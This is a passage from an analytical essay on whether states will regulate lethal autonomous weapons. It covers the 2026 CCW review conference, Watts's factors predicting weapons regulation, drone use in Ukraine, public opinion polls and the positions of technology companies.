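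Austria's delegate blamed a few delegations for deleting important paragraphs at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report understated the progress but was enough to start negotiations.

### The November 2026 conference

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several proposals for what the GGE should do next. 日本時事新聞 compared them with the decision, using the adopted version of the conference's final document.

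| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
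| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how most states began the week in favour of the proposal for a protocol by 2028 and then gave it up. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. On the last night, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

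The final decision requires the GGE to draw up, by consensus, an instrument that specifies how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must consider whether that law needs further codification or development. It must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Its first session will be from 1 to 5 March 2027.

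Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, writes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. They did keep their veto, and either can still block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. But the United States had asked for five years of work on a document that would definitely not be binding, and it got two years, with the document's legal status left open. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that he expects the work to clarify which weapons the law already forbids and which it only regulates, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The mandate has also moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, so the process is advancing, though slowly.

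The forecast by Reeves and colleagues has been correct so far. No binding instrument exists, and the CCW's parties have not agreed to negotiate one. Opposition from a few powerful states, combined with the consensus rule, explains this better than the lack of a definition does.

The reason those states object so strongly is less obvious, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. In May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. The United States could let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and stay out of it. One likely reason these states still object is that a treaty can put pressure on states that never join it, as the mine ban seems to have done.

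### Could a misuse or an armed group change this?

Reeves and colleagues expect "a new impetus" for legal limits if a military uses autonomous weapons unlawfully or an armed group acquires them.

In March 2021, the month the article was published, a UN panel of experts on Libya described a possible use of autonomous weapons in fighting a year earlier. The panel wrote that forces allied with the internationally recognised government had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops with drones and lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made loitering munition. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or that one had killed anybody.

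This was also probably not the kind of misuse the authors had in mind. The panel was investigating a breach of the arms embargo on Libya. Retreating soldiers who have not surrendered are normally lawful targets, whatever weapon the other side uses. The report got a lot of press attention, but nine months later the 2021 review conference only continued the talks.

It will often be unclear whether an autonomous weapon carried out a strike. A strike by an autonomous drone can look the same from the ground as one by a remotely piloted drone, and the army that launched it usually holds the only records that could show the difference. Advisory tools such as Israel's Lavender fall outside the agreed description of autonomous weapons, so a scandal over them would not necessarily increase support for a treaty on those weapons.

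Whether armed groups have already acquired autonomous weapons depends on the definition. The Islamic State's drones had human pilots, and the Libyan case involved forces on the government's side. But the UN disarmament office's page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* counts anti-personnel mines, which armed groups have used for decades, among weapons with autonomous functions. An ordinary mine would probably not count under the 2026 description, which requires a system to identify and select its target.

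Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy predicted only that such events would create new pressure, and it has grown. Delegates and campaigners now routinely cite the use of AI on the battlefield when they call for negotiations. But the added support has come from states without a decisive say in the CCW, while the United States has moved further from supporting a treaty. The negotiations on blinding lasers, by contrast, succeeded after the United States changed its position.

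## Whether a weapon's traits predict if states will regulate it

Reeves and colleagues base their case partly on politics and partly on the traits of the weapons themselves. They judge those traits using a scheme from Watts, who calls a weapon regulation-tolerant if states have proved willing to limit it by law, and regulation-resistant if they have not.

In his account, three legal principles are still the best predictors of whether regulation will succeed: unnecessary suffering, distinction (which he calls discrimination) and honor, which rules out treachery. States banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, because the injuries seemed needlessly cruel. They also quickly agreed that no army could use biological weapons and still comply with distinction.

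Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy mention the principles in one sentence but don't apply them, although applying them would have helped their case. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) points out that a bullet from a robot sentry does the same damage as one from a human sentry, and that armies already use some autonomous weapons in ways that respect distinction. If she is right, these weapons don't violate the principles by their nature, and the most reliable route to a ban is unavailable.

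The principles alone don't explain the record, so Watts adds six factors.

| Factor | Watts's finding | Historical example | Reeves and colleagues on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that reaches protected enemies or wins wars | Flame weapons reach dug-in troops and remain lawful against them | Counts against regulation |
| Novelty | The record is mixed | States restricted early bombing from the air but resisted limits on submarines | Unclear |
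| Deployment | States more readily restrict weapons that their armies have not yet adopted | Few armies had gas weapons when states restricted them in 1899 | Unclear, because some are in service and others are not |
| Medical compatibility | States more readily restrict weapons whose wounds defeat normal treatment | Undetectable fragments | No support for regulation, because the wounds would be ordinary |
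| Disruptiveness | Powerful states try to suppress weapons that threaten their position, and nearly always fail | A medieval church council banned the crossbow, without effect | May favour regulation |
| Notoriety | Public disapproval can make even useful weapons easier to restrict | Anti-personnel mines | May favour regulation |

### What carries the conclusion

Reeves and colleagues conclude from these factors that attempts at regulation "may ultimately prove unsuccessful". They don't assign weights to the factors, and a simple count would not support their conclusion, since only one factor clearly points against regulation and two may point towards it. The conclusion therefore has to rest almost entirely on effectiveness.

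A weapon's effectiveness can matter a good deal to whether states will regulate it. Watts thinks it may be the most important factor, a stronger claim than the article's remark that it "may play an important role". Crootof found that most failed bans involved weapons that were extremely effective and did a job nothing else could do at the time. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law writing for the Hoover Institution, likewise observes that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

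The article's evidence that autonomous weapons are effective consists mostly of predictions. The weapons might aim more accurately, react faster, confuse the enemy with random manoeuvres, operate for longer than a person could, and spare soldiers from dangerous missions. They might also work where communications are poor. This last advantage is probably the most important today, because jamming the radio link can stop a remotely piloted drone but not a drone that no longer needs the link. It also fits what Watts calls access, the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot.

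The war in Ukraine has since provided better evidence. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that both armies have fielded drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them. Armies under that much pressure would probably not keep adding these functions if they were useless.

Still, a weapon's effectiveness is easier to judge after states have decided whether to regulate it than before. Watts attributes the ban on chemical weapons partly to their poor military value, while Crootof says that they proved useful in many situations and that the ban is nonetheless one of the most effective in existence. Since scholars disagree about even the best-known case, forecasts based on effectiveness deserve less confidence than the history seems to give them.

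### Weapons already in service

The facts about deployment have changed more than those about any other factor. Reeves and colleagues call this factor difficult to apply and offer two examples, the Harpy and an American programme called ATLAS. The Harpy is a good example because Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China by 2015, according to Crootof, and whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

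ATLAS is a weaker example. It was meant to let combat vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. The crew could still make the decision to fire in a faster system, so the quoted aim does not show that ATLAS would have been autonomous.

Crootof had already argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons were not a thing of the future. She defines them as systems capable of selecting and engaging targets independently, using information they gather and constraints that people program in advance. What counts is the capability, even if an army normally keeps a person in charge. Her examples include:

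- the US Navy's Aegis defence system, which has a mode for firing by itself when its operators are assumed to be dead or injured
- a Russian sea mine that releases a torpedo at a passing ship, which Russia and China both use
- South Korean sentry guns for the border with the North, which reportedly consult human supervisors but also have a mode that needs none.

Crootof concludes that states will not willingly give up weapons that already do things no other weapon can. She also rejects the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, because armies are using some of them lawfully. But most of her examples attack radars, missiles, vehicles or ships, so they provide little evidence about whether an army can lawfully let a machine hunt for people.

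She also made her own list of eight traits of successful bans, meaning bans that states both adopt and largely obey. Only one, an active civil society campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Yet she wanted new law soon, in the form of rules instead of a ban, because rules could still influence how states develop and use the weapons. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy rely on much of the same evidence but take it as a reason to doubt both rules and a ban.

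By 2026 it was harder to call the deployment of autonomous weapons unclear. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. A *New York Times* investigation, reported in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), attributes the strike to an experimental targeting system. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

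Calling the drone "fully autonomous" may be too strong, because operators had directed it towards its destination. McAuliffe, writing a month later, describes the drones on both sides as semi-autonomous and says that fully autonomous ones do not yet dominate the battlefield. She thinks there could plausibly be hundreds or thousands of them within a few years. If that happens, a ban will be harder to get than it was in 2021.

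Watts describes widely deployed weapons as resistant to prohibition but "by no means prohibition proof". The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions began around 1970 and produced the two bans described above, but this took decades, and the bans do not cover the armies that matter most to the debate on autonomous weapons.

### Where the article departs from its source

Reeves and colleagues depart most clearly from Watts on disruptiveness. They cite him for the claim that strong military powers have been willing to accept rules on weapons that threaten their position. Watts does say that such powers seek these rules, but he adds that few if any of their efforts succeeded, and he calls disruptiveness "an especially strong indicator of regulation resistance". The crossbow threatened mounted nobles and the submarine threatened the British navy, and both weapons survived repeated attempts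 to suppress them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also read Watts as saying that disruptive weapons tend to resist regulation.

The article treats this factor as one that might help regulation, but according to the source it relies on, the factor makes regulation less likely. Correcting this mistake strengthens the pessimistic forecast.

The article has a better argument behind this mistake. It suggests only that fear of rogue states and armed groups could lead governments to agree on rules for selling and transferring autonomous weapons. Watts mainly asks how the law of armed conflict limits weapons in war, and by that test nuclear weapons are extremely resistant to regulation. Scharre and Lamberth also consider treaties against the spread of weapons, and they count limits on nuclear proliferation among the most successful arms agreements, though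 some states have violated them. Powerful states can evidently agree to keep a disruptive weapon from others while keeping it themselves.

It is doubtful that they could do the same with autonomous drones. Ruberry reports that the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia ran on a small Nvidia computer, which is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. A government can monitor a uranium enrichment plant much more easily than the second-hand trade in small computers.

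Reeves and colleagues overstate the weight Watts gives to notoriety. They write that he considers it one of the strongest indicators of whether states will regulate autonomous weapons, but in the passage they cite, he neither ranks it that high nor discusses autonomous weapons. He does support the weaker claim that notoriety makes regulation more likely. He says that public opinion has influenced weapons law and will probably do so more in future, and that patient lobbying made landmines easier to regulate even though they were effective and widely deployed.

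The article also makes two smaller slips in citing Watts. It quotes his phrase that medical compatibility has "impressive predictive value" but not his next sentence, where he claims only that weapons causing unusual wounds have been "marginally more tolerant" of regulation. And when it lists new weapons that resisted early regulation, it names submarines and nuclear weapons but omits blinding lasers, which Watts includes in the same sentence. That omission is awkward because the laser ban is the article's main example of successful early action.

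### Banning a weapon or limiting its use

The article reports Watts's finding that undeployed weapons are easier to regulate. The most consequential omission is his finding that states resist bans on widely deployed weapons but have sometimes accepted limits on how armies use them.

In footnote 60, Reeves and colleagues admit two problems with applying the model. Most of the historical examples, such as blinding lasers and napalm, involve attempts to ban a weapon completely, while autonomous weapons are more likely to end up under a legal framework. The examples also concern single weapons, while "autonomous weapons" covers aircraft, missile defences, drones and more. Reeves and colleagues still think the exercise "may be instructive". They account for the variety of weapons when they discuss deployment, but they do not account for the difference between a ban and a framework.

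Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy should also have allowed for the difference between banning a weapon and limiting its use. Campaigners wanted to outlaw incendiary weapons such as napalm, and states refused because the weapons were too effective. But the same states accepted a protocol to the CCW that limits the use of incendiaries where civilians are concentrated. This limit on an effective weapon already in service is a closer precedent for the proposals now in Geneva than the ban on lasers. Lewis's landmine model, described above, is based on a similar case.

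Sauer explains in *Stepping back from the brink* that most people expect new law on autonomous weapons to require meaningful human control over the use of force rather than ban a category of weapons. Under such a law, an army could keep its drones but would have to change how it operates them.

How much the army would lose depends on the rule. It might lose little under a limit on the area and duration of a search. A requirement that someone approve every strike by radio would remove the advantage of a drone that can fight through jamming, and states that value this advantage would probably resist the rule as firmly as they would a ban. States may therefore reject a proposal even if it is called regulation instead of prohibition.

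The second problem in the footnote is a reason to score different weapons separately. A ship's defence against incoming missiles is effective, has been in service for decades and upsets hardly anyone. A drone that searches for people is newer and much more notorious. The two would score differently on the six factors, and an average of their scores wouldn't usefully predict whether states will regulate either. This is also a reason to think a proposal aimed at weapons that target people has better prospects than one that covers all autonomous weapons.

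In a section headed "Equivocations," Watts concedes that politics, culture, history and religion may matter more than a weapon's traits, and that timing and personalities can decide the outcome. He adds that states can reject a ban on a weapon while accepting limits on it, and that strong signs for or against regulation might outweigh weaker ones on the other side. With so many allowances, his model could fit almost any result after the fact, so it works better as a checklist than as a forecast.

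The list also has gaps. Scharre and Lamberth build on it by separating whether states want a limit from whether they could make one work. The second question depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in combat, how easily others can check compliance, and how many states have to join. Compliance looks difficult to check for autonomous weapons. Crootof notes that outsiders could not even establish from published reports how autonomous the South Korean sentry guns were. The article mentions enforcement only in passing, although it is a stronger reason for doubt than medical compatibility, which gets its own heading.

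### Watts's own verdict

Watts himself applied the model to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He found signs of both tolerance of regulation and resistance to it, but the signs of resistance, "especially uncertainty as to effectiveness", outweighed the others. He thought states were unlikely to accept either a pre-emptive ban or a specific regulation with meaningful ratification in the immediate future.

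Surprisingly, Reeves and colleagues do not cite Watts's paper, though Watts asks the same question, uses the same method and reaches the same answer for a different reason. Reeves and colleagues argue that states hold back from regulation because the weapons seem likely to be very effective, while Watts argues that the main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how effective they are.

States may become more or less willing to regulate autonomous weapons as they learn how well the weapons work. By Watts's reasoning, poor performance in combat could have made states more willing to limit them. The evidence from Ukraine so far suggests that the weapons are effective, and his 2015 model predicts that proven effectiveness makes states even less willing to accept limits. His 2016 forecast covered specific regulation as well as bans, so he did not think that the better record of limits on use would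 be enough to produce a treaty soon. Ten years later there is no treaty, and the November 2026 conference did not agree to negotiate one.

### Public opinion and the companies

The article's evidence of notoriety is a poll that Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in November and December 2018. Across 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. In the United States, 52% opposed it. Ipsos repeated the poll in 28 countries in December 2020 and again found about three in five respondents opposed.

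Reeves and colleagues sensibly compare this with work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who published two survey experiments on the American public in 2016. Horowitz varied the circumstances he described to respondents instead of asking about the weapons in the abstract. Respondents were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups might be developing them, and much more supportive of using them when this would protect American troops.

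A government would be deciding in those circumstances, so the experiments are a better guide than the polls to how much resistance it would meet at home. But they covered only Americans, and people answering a survey about imaginary troops may react differently to a real strike that kills civilians. Watts also points out that even in democracies voters rarely have a direct say in what weapons their country buys. The American position has hardened despite majority opposition in the polls.

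The article ends with the question of whether objections from well-known companies and public figures, including Google and Elon Musk, might sway public opinion. Google announced in 2018 that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, a pledge Trumbull quotes in *Autonomous Weapons*. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one. The dispute may have made autonomous weapons more notorious, but a company's refusal binds only that company, and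 the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that asks for fewer assurances.
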